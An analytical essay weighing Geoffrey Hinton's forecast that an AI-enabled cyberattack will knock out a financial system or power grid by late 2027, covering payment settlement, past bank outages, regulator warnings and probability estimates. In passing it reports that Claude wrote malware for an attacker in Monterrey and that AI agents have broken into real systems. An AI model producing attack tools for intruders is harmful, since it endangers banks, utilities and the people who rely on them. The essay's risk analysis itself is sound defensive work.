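Most payments can wait a few hours, unlike electricity supply, which has to match demand second by second. A transfer that arrives six hours late is an inconvenience, but the banks catch up in the evening, so a brief stoppage does little harm. For the financial system to be down for a week, as in Hinton's second example, payments would have to stay stopped while skilled people with government backing worked around the clock to restart them.

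### From the till to the central bank

Suppose somebody in Toronto buys $40 of groceries with a debit card. The shop's terminal sends a payment request to a processor, a company that handles card payments for shops. The processor passes it to Interac, Canada's debit network, which forwards it to the customer's bank. The bank checks the card and the balance, takes $40 off the account and sends an approval back along the same route, all within a few seconds.

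The customer leaves with the groceries, but the two banks haven't settled the payment yet. They add the $40 to millions of other payments in the Automated Clearing Settlement System (ACSS), which calculates what each bank owes after payments in opposite directions cancel out. If Bank A's customers spent $50 million at shops that use Bank B, and Bank B's customers spent $46 million at shops that use Bank A, then Bank A owes Bank B $4 million. The next business day, the banks pay these differences through Lynx, Canada's system for large payments, which moves money between their accounts at the Bank of Canada. Economists call the money in these accounts reserves.

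Other countries have similar layers. The American equivalent of Lynx is Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Employers usually send wages in large batches through a clearing system rather than the card network, so a card network failure would not stop them. Shoppers might not notice a failure at the central bank for a day or two, because banks could keep approving purchases while their debts to each other piled up.

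### Four things that "down" could mean

One bank can go offline while the others keep working. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* gives the example of New Zealand's Kiwibank, where repeated attacks in September 2021 kept customers out of their accounts without affecting their money or data. A more destructive attack in April 2011 wiped data from many of the servers at Nonghyup, a large South Korean bank. Customers couldn't use cash machines or online banking for several days, and some services took weeks to return. South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea. So hackers could take down a major bank for days long before they had AI to help them, but South Koreans with accounts at other banks could still pay for things.

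A shared payment system can also fail while every bank's own computers work, so that customers see their balances but can't pay anyone at another bank. This kind of failure fits Hinton's words best. An older entry in the national risk register, the UK Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, describes a hostile state or criminal gang encrypting one such system and its backup. The system is then unavailable "for at least a week" and works only partly for a few weeks after that. This is a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The British government therefore already prepares for an outage as long as the one Hinton forecast.

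Attackers could instead alter records of who owns what or steal money. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI.

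The Binance theft didn't stop the payment system from working, and anyone who kept no money at Binance could carry on as usual. Protections against losing money also differ from protections against an outage. Walsh (2026), in *Why the world's banks are so worried about Anthropic's latest AI model*, reassures Australians that the government insures the first A$250,000 of their deposits and that banks have to reimburse fraud victims who weren't at fault. These measures help people who have lost money, but not people who can't reach their money in time to pay the rent.

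### Why altered records take longer to put right

In an availability failure, the records are intact but nobody can use them, whereas in an integrity failure, somebody has altered the records and nobody knows which to trust.

A bank recovers from an availability failure by setting up clean machines, copying back last night's records and re-entering today's payments. Recovery is harder if an intruder has altered the records. For example, an intruder could change the balances of 100,000 accounts at a bank with 10 million customers, three weeks before anyone noticed. Only 1% of the balances would be wrong, but the bank wouldn't know which ones, so it couldn't rely on any of them. Last night's copy would contain the same errors. The bank would have to find a copy from before the intrusion and replay three weeks of payments, checking them against the records of other banks and employers, and some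 customers would already have spent money they never had.

Reversing the mistakes is difficult too. Fedwire payments are final, so a bank can't call one back, as Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) point out in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. They think a bank with corrupted data would probably stop paying rather than risk sending huge sums to the wrong places. The integrity failure would then cause an availability failure. If an attack damaged the records of several banks, they write, reconciling them would be "an unprecedented task".

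British planners have become more pessimistic about recovery. In the older scenario, recovery would take months, and some data might be lost for good. In the latest edition, restoring the systems could take years, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*.

But altering a bank's records without anyone noticing is hard. Every payment appears in at least two sets of books, and banks compare theirs with other banks' every day. If an intruder only raised some balances, the bank's accounts would no longer balance by that evening. Hiding the change for three weeks would take detailed knowledge of how that bank keeps its books, just as wrecking a turbine takes knowledge of the turbine. An attacker who only wants chaos can let people discover that the records are wrong.

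### A bank that receives but can't send

A bank can do a lot of damage to other banks if it simply stops sending payments. Fedwire records a payment as soon as the sender's request arrives, even if the receiving bank's computers are down. A bank that hackers have disabled therefore keeps receiving money that it can't pay out.

In a simple example, three banks each start the day with $10 billion in reserves. On a normal day, A pays B $8 billion and C $4 billion, B pays A $7 billion and C $2 billion, and C pays A $5 billion and B $1 billion. Each bank receives as much as it pays and ends the day with $10 billion, but one day hackers stop A from sending payments.

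| Reserves at the end of the day ($ billion) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A can't send, first day | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| A can't send, second day | 34 | −6 | 2 |
| A can't send, but B and C stop paying it at once | 10 | 9 | 11 |

The total is always $30 billion, so no money has disappeared. But B, which nobody has attacked, can't make all its payments on the second day unless somebody lends to it. The last row shows that B and C would be nearly unharmed if they knew about the problem immediately and stopped paying A, although their customers' payments to and from A would still fail.

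Eisenbach and colleagues did this with the real Fedwire payments from 2018, which averaged about $2.8 trillion a day. They called it a "pre-mortem", an examination of a disaster before it happens. For each day, they removed all payments sent by one of the five most active banks, left other banks' payments unchanged and recalculated every bank's reserves. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days. If the standard deviation of B's reserves in the example were $1 billion, its threshold would be $8 billion, and both B and C would be impaired on the first day.

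On average, only 6% of the other banks became impaired, but they were mostly big and held 38% of bank assets. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), puts the average share of assets at 31%. Attackers who knew enough to choose the worst day could increase the effect by about 63%. If hackers disabled a technology company that serves several large and medium-sized banks, the average rose to 60% of assets. An attack on a well-chosen group of banks with under $10 billion in assets each, including branches of foreign banks, was enough to impair one of the top five on 180 of the year's 250 business days.

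The study also covers a full working week. The combined shortfall (the amount needed to bring impaired banks back up to their thresholds) grows from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion on the fifth, when 37% of institutions have negative balances.

The impaired banks in these numbers are short of cash but still open. The week-long calculation also assumes that the other banks keep paying the disabled one for five days and that the Federal Reserve doesn't step in. Central banks can lend quickly, and the Federal Reserve expanded its balance sheet by more than $1 trillion in March 2020 alone. Lending wouldn't help a disabled bank work out which customers to pay, though, and frightened banks might hold on to their cash. When Eisenbach and colleagues allowed for banks holding on to cash, the missed payments came to more than 2.5 times America's daily output, or about $200 billion.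 That is roughly 7% of the value of a normal day's Fedwire payments, so most of the money would still move even then.

A real case in November 2023 looked a little like the example. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, cut off the New York brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank. Staff sent trade details by messenger on a USB stick, and the brokerage temporarily owed another bank, BNY, $9 billion. ICBC put more money into the brokerage, and the market for US government bonds kept working.

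### A week without payments

No modern country has lost all its electronic payments for a week, but several have closed their banks for that long or longer.

| Closure | Length | What kept working |
|---|---|---|
| United States, March 1933: the president closes all banks to stop panic withdrawals | About a week, then reopening in stages | Cash, credit at shops, locally printed substitute money |
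| Ireland, 1970: a pay dispute shuts the main banks | About six and a half months | Cash, cheques accepted on trust, some smaller banks |
| Cyprus, March 2013: the government closes banks during a bailout | Nearly two weeks | Cash machines with daily limits, some card payments |
| Greece, summer 2015: the government closes banks during a debt crisis | Three weeks | Up to €60 a day from cash machines, cards and transfers within the country |

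In all four cases the banks' records were sound. Cyprus and Greece were also nearly the opposite of a cyberattack, because their payment systems worked but the banks were short of money.

In another scenario, a country's card networks and transfers between banks all stop on a Monday morning. Cards fail at the till, although some terminals can approve small purchases and send the details later. People carrying cash can still shop. Many others go to cash machines, some of which depend on the same broken network. Banks queue the payments they can't send, and the central bank announces that it will stay open late.

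By **Tuesday and Wednesday** the working cash machines are running out, and shops have to decide which customers to give credit to. Ireland managed this well in 1970. People kept writing cheques that nobody could cash at a bank, and publicans and shopkeepers, who knew which customers would pay, accepted the cheques and passed them on. A supermarket cashier today doesn't know the customers, and few customers own a chequebook. Large companies would find it easier to trade on credit, since they already deliver goods to each other that way.

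Financial markets would also be in trouble by then. Banks and investment funds borrow huge sums overnight against government bonds in the repo market. *Short-Circuiting Short-Term Funding*, a 2026 paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, finds that borrowers deal with a small and stable set of lenders, so they can't easily replace one they lose. *Repo market exposed to $100 billion-plus cyber tail risk, OFR warns* reports that a one-day outage at one of the 137 lenders studied usually has little effect, but in the worst cases the effect is very large. If every lender lost its payments for days, the authorities would almost certainly close the markets. The New York Stock Exchange stayed shut for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

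On **Thursday and Friday**, wages are due for people paid weekly. In the last week of the month, most other people's wages are due then too, along with rent and mortgage payments. Employers' payment instructions would still be stuck in the queue, and the missed wages would make the outage much worse than one lasting a day. Governments could tell landlords and lenders to wait, but people with no savings and no cash would already be short of food.

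When the system restarts the following Monday, it has five working days of payments to catch up on. If it can handle 50% more than its normal volume, clearing the backlog takes another ten working days. Irish banks needed months to sort through their cheques in 1970 and 1971.

People may also withdraw their money as soon as they can. William Silber's *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009) describes how Americans did the opposite in 1933, returning more than half of their hoarded cash to the banks within two weeks. They believed the government's promise that only sound banks would reopen. After a cyberattack, a government would have to persuade people that their account balances were correct, and it might not know whether they were.

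### Failures that ended sooner

On Friday 8 July 2022 a maintenance update went wrong at Rogers, one of Canada's biggest telecoms companies. The payment network Interac, which Canadians used 20 million times a day (Interac, 2022), depended on Rogers's network, so debit cards and e-Transfers stopped working across the country. Vixio's *Canadian Telco Outage Causes Payments System Havoc* reports that several banks' cash machines also failed, and that Interac was fully working again on Saturday morning.

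Payments Canada's *Q3 Delivery Roadmap update* (2022) says that Lynx and the ACSS stayed fully operational during the Rogers outage, so banks could still settle with each other. Cash still worked, as did credit cards at shops with another internet connection. Interac later signed up a backup supplier, according to Finextra's *Interac adds backup supplier following Rogers outage* (2022).

A faulty CrowdStrike update caused a much larger outage in July 2024. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and about 3% were still down almost a week later. The main payment systems kept running, partly because many core banking systems don't run on Windows. The update also didn't damage any records, and people soon knew what had caused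 the crashes and how to fix them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) mentions failures of the European Central Bank's TARGET payment system in February 2025 and the Bank of England's equivalent in 2023. Both were running again the same day. In July 2024 ransomware hit C-Edge, a company that runs technology for small Indian banks. India's payments authority cut C-Edge off from the national network to protect everyone else, and about 300 banks lost access to payments for roughly a day.

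Some technical failures at individual banks have lasted longer than a week. In June 2012 a botched software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland group affected more than 6.5 million customers in Britain. Most of the group's systems recovered within days, but its Irish subsidiary, Ulster Bank, took about three weeks. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and for weeks many of them had trouble reaching their accounts or making payments. Regulators found that TSB didn't return to normal business until December. Like the attack on Nonghyup, these long outages each happened inside one banking group, where complicated software makes recovery slow. The systems that banks share have come back quickly.

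That pattern should reassure people more about accidents than about attacks. Unlike a faulty update, an intruder may have left a way back in on several machines, and may attack again on the day the system reopens. Accidents are also more common. According to The Record, an earlier British risk register put the chance of an accidental failure of critical financial infrastructure at more than 25%, and rated a cyberattack on infrastructure as less likely.

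### What Lloyd's thinks it would cost

Lloyd's (2023) and its partners at Cambridge modelled three versions of a scenario in which hackers attack a major payment system and disrupt businesses around the world. The mildest costs the world economy $2.3 trillion over five years and has a 1-in-30 chance of happening in a given year. The worst costs $16 trillion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The average across the three is $3.5 trillion, about 12 days of the world's output in 2023. The United States loses $1.1 trillion of that, more than any other country. A full recovery is expected by the third year.

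The probabilities are less reliable than the cost estimates. Nobody has seen such an attack, so a figure like 1 in 30 rests on judgement, and Lloyd's says that both cost and frequency are hard to model. Lloyd's also gives a good reason to doubt that the attack would work. Most payments firms run their own software, with few parts in common, and strict rules keep different kinds of payment separate. Lloyd's says an attacker would have to be "extremely sophisticated" to bring down more than one part of the payments system at once.

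### What officials said after Mythos

Finance officials became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it because of its hacking ability. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street's biggest firms to discuss it, according to Axios' *AI's threat to your money*. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting with Canadian banks. Its governor, Tiff Macklem, told reporters that the financial system had to "come to grips" with such models, but that nobody yet knew the full implications, Global News reported. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told CBS News that the world could not protect its monetary system "against massive cyber risks", as quoted in Moneywise's *Bank executives are losing sleep over the 'patch gap'*.

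The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warned in May that AI could find a flaw in the operating systems, cloud providers or networks that banks share, and that attackers could then strike many banks before anyone had installed a fix. The IMF said banks were still protected because few people had access to models that could find such flaws, and because banks' specialised software is closed, so attackers can't study it as they can open-source code. It expected both protections to weaken quickly. The first already has to some extent, since the public can now use stronger models than Mythos Preview, though with safeguards.

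In June the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the EU's whole financial system, issued its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). It says that AI can turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, where experts used to need days or weeks. The ESRB expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term. Banks test each fix before installing it, because a bad one can crash their systems. The ESRB says that if AI finds too many serious flaws at once, banks will have to either leave some unfixed or test less and risk causing an outage themselves.

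The strongest warning came on 31 August from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up to watch for risks that cross borders. He told G20 finance ministers that the cyber risk from advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to The Record. He asked firms to prepare for several of them failing at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. In *AI-enabled hacks could wreak havoc on the financial system, international watchdog warns*, Brownell (2026) gave the Rogers outage as an example of the disruption to prepare for.

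Bailey's other concerns make the cyber warning more serious. According to the FSB's summary (2026), his letter also warns of high asset prices and weaknesses in government debt and private lending. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, used two decades of data and found that a cyberattack would do systematically more damage when markets were already under stress.

None of these officials predicted that payments would stop for a week. Warning people is part of their job, and they would look foolish if a disaster came after they had kept quiet. American regulators have noted that cyber incidents have not yet caused a major disruption to financial stability, according to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*. Still, central bankers choose their words carefully, and it is rare for so many of them to say something this alarming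 within five months.

### What would shorten an outage

Under international standards, operators of important payment systems should plan to restart within two hours of a disruption and finish the day's settlement by that evening. This is realistic after a fire or an equipment failure, because operators keep a second site running. But a cyberattack may spread to the second site, because the two sites constantly copy each other's data. The standard-setters, CPMI and IOSCO, acknowledged in their 2016 guidance that an operator shouldn't restart within two hours if that would make things worse. In 2022 they found that a few operators had no adequate plan for meeting the target after a cyberattack. Their *Cyber resilience toolkit*, published in September 2026, gives more practical advice.

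Offline data vaults address the copying problem. In 2015, American banks set up Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which members save customers' account records every night in a form that nobody can later change, cut off from the bank's network. If hackers destroyed a bank's systems, the bank could use its vault to give customers access to their money again, possibly through another bank. This works well against an attacker who wipes or encrypts everything, but less well against one who quietly altered the records weeks earlier, unless the vault still holds a copy from before the change.

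Banks also rehearse together. In November 2025 SIFMA, the trade association for Wall Street, ran an exercise that combined a major hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, a failure of shared financial infrastructure and a cyberattack by a state using a previously unknown flaw (SIFMA, 2026). Such exercises mostly test whether people know whom to call, and they can't prove that a wiped system will restart. Knowing whom to call still matters a good deal, because in the three-bank example B and C escaped almost unharmed if they learned quickly that A was in trouble.

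Governments can also deliberately close banks and markets and reopen them in stages. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest a bank holiday as one response to an attack that damages systems or records, since it gives engineers time and stops the damage from spreading. After the 1933 bank holiday, banks in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank reopened first, then those in other large cities, then the rest. After a cyberattack, the authorities would probably restart settlement between banks first, then wage and benefit payments, then card payments, and leave share trading until later.

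This power to close banks could also cause the outage Hinton forecast. If a finance minister closed the banks for a week because nobody could vouch for their records, the financial system would be offline for that week, even if the attackers had disabled only a few machines.

### The most plausible version

A week-long outage at one large bank is the most plausible version, because Nonghyup and Ulster Bank had outages that lasted nearly that long or longer. But the rest of the financial system would still be working, and most of the country could still pay for things. A worldwide outage is the least plausible, because countries run separate settlement systems with different software, and an attacker would have to defeat many recovery teams at once.

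The middle case is an attack on something that many banks in one country share, such as a debit network or a company that runs their computers. The Rogers and C-Edge failures showed that a single fault in a shared system can stop payments for millions of people or hundreds of banks. AI is most useful to an attacker here, because these systems include common software in which AI models are already finding thousands of flaws. A break-in alone would probably stop payments for a day or two. To make the outage last a week, the attackers would also have to destroy the backups, or leave enough doubt about the records that the operator and the government didn't dare to restart the system.

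The second route looks more likely than the first. Attackers wouldn't need to alter many records or know a bank's books well enough to hide the changes, since a few visible errors and a public boast might be enough. Cash would still circulate, another card network would probably still work, and the central bank would keep lending. Hinton could fairly say his forecast of a week-long outage had come true if most people in a large country couldn't use their usual way of paying for that long, but it would be more like a long and frightening version of the Rogers outage than the disappearance of money.

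## Whether it is likely by the end of 2027

Even if a disaster is possible and gets easier to cause every month, it may not be likely in the next 14 months. The date is the boldest part of Hinton's forecast. A year and a half earlier, he had allowed ten years for a smaller event.

### From ten years to 14 months

In an interview that CBS (2025) aired on 26 April 2025, Hinton said that AI was going to be "very good at designing cyber attacks" and that he no longer thought Canadian banks were safe. He "wouldn't be at all surprised" if an attack took down a Canadian bank within ten years. My Money Blog, a personal finance site, published an excerpt from the transcript.

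Silva-Braga asked what "take down" meant. Hinton imagined an attacker selling shares that the bank held for him, and his money being gone. He had therefore spread his savings over three banks. If each bank had a 10% chance of such an attack over the decade, and the attacks were independent, a customer with everything in one bank would have a 10% chance of losing it all. With savings split equally over three banks, the chance of losing at least a third rises to 27%, but the chance of losing everything falls to 0.1%. That is a sensible trade-off against theft, but if a shared payment system stopped, he would be locked out of all three banks at once, and some cash at home would be more useful.

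He also said that if one bank went down, the others would "get a lot more serious". Eighteen months later, he made the same argument on a larger scale, about governments and Chernobyl.

By November 2026 Hinton had widened his forecast from one bank to a financial system or a power grid, and had moved the deadline from 2035 to 2027. His wording had also become more definite, changing from "wouldn't be at all surprised" to "we'll see".

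In the published accounts, Hinton gives no probability for the new forecast and doesn't explain how he reached the date. The most likely explanation is that AI had improved faster than he expected, as he was already saying in the 2025 interview, and that agents had since begun breaking into real systems. Landymore reports that he cited those break-ins as a cause for concern. They are a good reason to shorten a ten-year estimate, but they don't explain why he chose 2027 rather than, for example, 2029.

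He does give numbers for other dangers. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, a written report of the 2025 interview, gives his estimate of a 10% to 20% risk that AI will eventually take control from people. That figure can't be used to estimate the likelihood of power cuts in 2027.

### The British government's forecast

The closest official forecast appeared on the same day as Hinton's interview. The NCSC called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

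British intelligence analysts share a fixed scale on which "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* also advises them against sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because readers can't tell how probable the writer thinks Y is. Hinton's remark that a disaster "may be enough" to make people pay attention has the same problem.

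The deadline is less clear than the probability. Martin and The Straits Times give it as "by 2028", while EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives it as "before 2028", which would match Hinton's deadline. The NCSC's own headline gives it as "within two years", which would be November 2028.

The event the NCSC forecasts is also much smaller. A gang that locked one hospital's appointment system would fulfil that forecast without affecting the power supply. EconoTimes reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. About 75% had suspected links to states, which leaves roughly 50 that did not. If just one incident a year, on average, were a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one in two years would be 86%, in the middle of the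 "highly likely" range.

Even a very expensive attack can fall outside Hinton's forecast. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the company about £196 million and that, according to the NCSC, it contributed to Britain's economy growing by only 0.1% that quarter. But people elsewhere in the country still had power and could pay for things.

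The NCSC made two other forecasts for 2028 and rated both "highly likely". In July the government told Parliament that the agency expected attackers to use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology. In its annual review, the agency also forecast that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals. Either forecast could come true without a large outage.

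The NCSC has a fair record of predicting the general trend. In January 2024 it judged, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, that the more advanced uses of AI in attacks were unlikely before 2025. The first widely discussed case in which AI carried out most of an attack came in November 2025. In its 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI tools to let a wider range of attackers break in, and the spread of the free hacking program Artex fits that. But the timing of an attack that blacks out a country is harder to predict than the general improvement in attackers' tools.

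Outsiders can't fully check its reasoning either. The latest assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), draws partly on classified intelligence.

### Other forecasters and sceptics

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. Martin quotes it as saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Its warning was as urgent as Hinton's, but the alliance was describing a change in abilities and didn't predict a particular disaster.

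In an earlier survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023*, 93% of cybersecurity leaders and 86% of business leaders thought a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" was at least somewhat likely within two years. The event that came closest was probably the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims for much of the American health system. Many hospitals and pharmacies struggled to get paid for weeks. The CrowdStrike failure that July reached more countries, but it was an accident. Nobody can say whether the experts were right, because the survey didn't define "catastrophic", and "somewhat likely" could mean 20% or 60%.

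Forecasting sites such as Metaculus avoid this by fixing in advance what counts as the event and who decides whether it happened. People then give probabilities, which the site can score afterwards. However, readers could learn little about the chance of a national power cut from a forecast about any AI-related incident costing $1 billion.

The NCSC's 2024 forecast had sceptics from the start. Kolochenko, the head of a security firm, told Computer Weekly that the effect of generative AI on cybercrime seemed "overestimated, to put it mildly". Kolochenko argued that language models could write phishing emails and primitive malware but couldn't launder a ransom or set up servers that are hard to shut down, and that the ransomware business already worked very well without them.

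The part about primitive malware now looks outdated, given the program that Claude wrote for the Monterrey attacker. The part about money still applies to criminals, but not to states, which don't need a ransom.

Martin reports that the NCSC, despite its gloomy headline, expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own their networks and can change them, watch them closely and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The NCSC adds that defenders have to invest to benefit from this.

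### The arithmetic

A simple formula turns a yearly rate into a chance over 14 months. Suppose outages of one kind happen at random, at an average rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) a year. Divide a period of t years into n short slices, each with a λt/n chance of an outage. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices get shorter, where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one outage is therefore:

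P = 1 − e^(−λt)

At a rate of 0.1 a year, or one outage a decade, the chance of at least one outage in fourteen months (about 1.17 years) is about 11%. For a 50% chance, the rate would have to be about 0.59 a year, or one every 20 months. Hinton's "We'll see" sounds more confident than 50%. If he meant 80%, the rate would have to be about 1.4 a year.

The historical record supports a rate of roughly 0.1 a year for the power cut. In the almost 11 years since hackers first cut off power in Ukraine, no confirmed cyberattack has caused a power cut on the scale Hinton described. A common rule of thumb for something that has never happened is to count it as having happened once, which gives 1/11, or 0.09 a year. An even chance of the power cut alone by the end of 2027 would require a rate of 0.59 a year. If the rate had been that high all along, the chance of no such power cut in those years would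 have been less than 0.2%, so an even chance now would require the rate to have risen about sixfold.

The same formula converts other forecasts into chances over 14 months. If "wouldn't be at all surprised" meant a 50% chance over ten years, Hinton's 2025 remark implied about an 8% chance of an attack on a single Canadian bank. The mildest payment-system attack that Lloyd's modelled in 2023, at 1 in 30 a year, has about a 4% chance, but it would disrupt businesses worldwide, while the outage Hinton forecast might not. The NCSC's 80% to 90%, if it covers two years, becomes 61% to 74%, but for an event that could be as small as one locked hospital system.

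Either of Hinton's two examples would fulfil his forecast. If each has an 11% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.89², or about 21%.

The power cuts and the financial outage aren't independent, though. A war would give the same hackers a motive for both, and one flaw in widely used software could let them into both power companies and banks. A long power cut would also stop card terminals and cash machines by itself. On the other hand, an attack on the grid might frighten banks into protecting themselves in time.

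These links make little difference to the chance of at least one event. If each event has an 11% chance, the chance of at least one ranges from 11%, if they always happen together, to 22%, if they never do. The links matter more for the chance of both, which is about 1% if the events are independent but could be as high as 11%. In either case, the choice of rate matters far more than the links.

### Why past rates may mislead

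British planners judge the chance of an attack by what hostile groups want to do and are able to do, rather than by past rates. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments look only two years ahead for attacks, whereas they use extensive data and modelling to estimate the chance of accidents and severe weather over five years. Past rates are a weaker guide to attacks because attackers get new tools every few months.

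If the rate rises, starting at λ₀ and doubling every d years, λt in the formula becomes λ₀ × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.693. Each scenario in the table starts at a rate of 0.1 a year. The two doubling times used are AISI's estimates for the length of hacking task AI can complete.

| Rate for each scenario | Chance of one named scenario | Chance of at least one, if independent |
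|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 a year | 11% | 21% |
| Doubles every 8 months | 20% | 37% |
| Doubles every 4.7 months | 32% | 54% |

Under the assumptions in the bottom row, Hinton is slightly more likely than not to be right. Those assumptions include outages becoming more frequent exactly as fast as AI improves on tests of hacking ability. Nothing suggests that attackers' motivation or knowledge of the equipment is growing that quickly.

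Defenders are using AI too. Martin reports that a British pilot scheme used it to find hundreds of possible weaknesses in live government systems, some of them critical. Britain is spending £70 million on a centre to look for weaknesses across its infrastructure and economy, and £60 million on the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. Little of this is likely to protect a substation by the end of 2027, but it could help in later years.

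A starting rate of 0.1 a year is also high for both scenarios. Countries have depended on electronic payments for at least 30 years, and none has lost all of them for a week, so the rule of thumb gives about 0.03 a year for the financial outage. Adding 0.09 for the power cut gives a 13% chance of at least one of the two by the end of 2027 if the rates stay constant, and about 25% if they double every eight months.

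The requirement that AI be involved lowers these figures less than one might expect, because most serious attackers will probably use AI for much of their work by late 2027. Almost any cyberattack large enough to count would then be AI-enabled, though that could be hard to prove.

An estimate of about 15% seems reasonable, with a wide margin on both sides. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", and a single new model could make this estimate look too low. On the British scale, 15% is "highly unlikely", but it is still a high probability for an event that could leave tens of millions of people without electricity or a way to pay.

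### Hinton's record

Hinton's best-known forecast with a specific timeframe was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hinton's critics often leave out the ten-year figure in his radiology forecast. One reader, commenting on a blog post by Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, wrote that interviewers should ask Hinton about the radiologists before taking any of his predictions seriously. The reader claimed Hinton had said AI would make radiologists "worthless" in five years, which is stronger than what he said. Marcus made a similar complaint about interviewers in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*,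 accusing another CBS programme of making "essentially zero effort" to press Hinton on his facts.

The five-year forecast was wrong. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The deadline for the ten-year version passed in the autumn of 2026, around the time he made his new forecast.

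Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he paid too little attention to the rest of their job and to how slowly hospitals change. He judged the technology fairly well, and AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for the result. He could be making the same mistake about outages, since breaking into a network is only part of causing one.

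Hinton expected AI to affect one profession sooner than it did, but he has also underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the 2027 forecast depends on both kinds of judgment. Until 2023 he thought that AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years off. That May he changed this to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", and two years later he told CBS that AI had again developed faster than he thought.

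One failed forecast can't show how reliable Hinton is. Judging that would take dozens of his forecasts with stated probabilities, to check whether events he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Philip Tetlock tested 284 political experts this way in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that those who appeared most in the media tended to be less accurate. They were forecasting politics rather than technology, but the finding is a reason not to treat Hinton's fame or Nobel Prize as evidence for the date he gave.

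### What would count

Without agreed criteria, Hinton's supporters could say that any serious hack in 2027 fulfilled his forecast, and his critics could dismiss almost any event less severe than Chernobyl. The thresholds below are somewhat arbitrary but precise enough for a forecasting site to use.

| | Hit | Near miss | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | At least 20 million people lose electricity, or get too little for normal use, for three hours | At least 1 million people, but too few or too briefly for a hit | Fewer than 1 million people |
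| Payments | At least 20 million people can't use their usual way of paying for seven days in a row | The same for two to six days, or a week at one major bank | Less than two days, or a theft that leaves payments working |
| AI's part | Published evidence that an AI system did a substantial part of the attack | AI's part is likely but unproven, or an AI system failed without an attack | AI did only minor tasks, or nobody has evidence of any |
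| Date | Begins by 31 December 2027 | Begins in the first half of 2028 | Begins later |

To count as a hit, an event must meet the conditions for AI's role and the date, as well as those for either power or payments. The power condition's threshold of twenty million people is about half the population of Canada, so the outage would have to affect most of a large country or several small ones. The Iberian blackout was easily big enough. The British power cut of 2019 would be a near miss even if an AI agent had caused it, because it was over in 45 minutes. If a government closed banks because of an attack, the closure would count towards the seven days. An AI-enabled disaster of another kind could still fulfil Hinton's general forecast, but the table covers only the two events he named.

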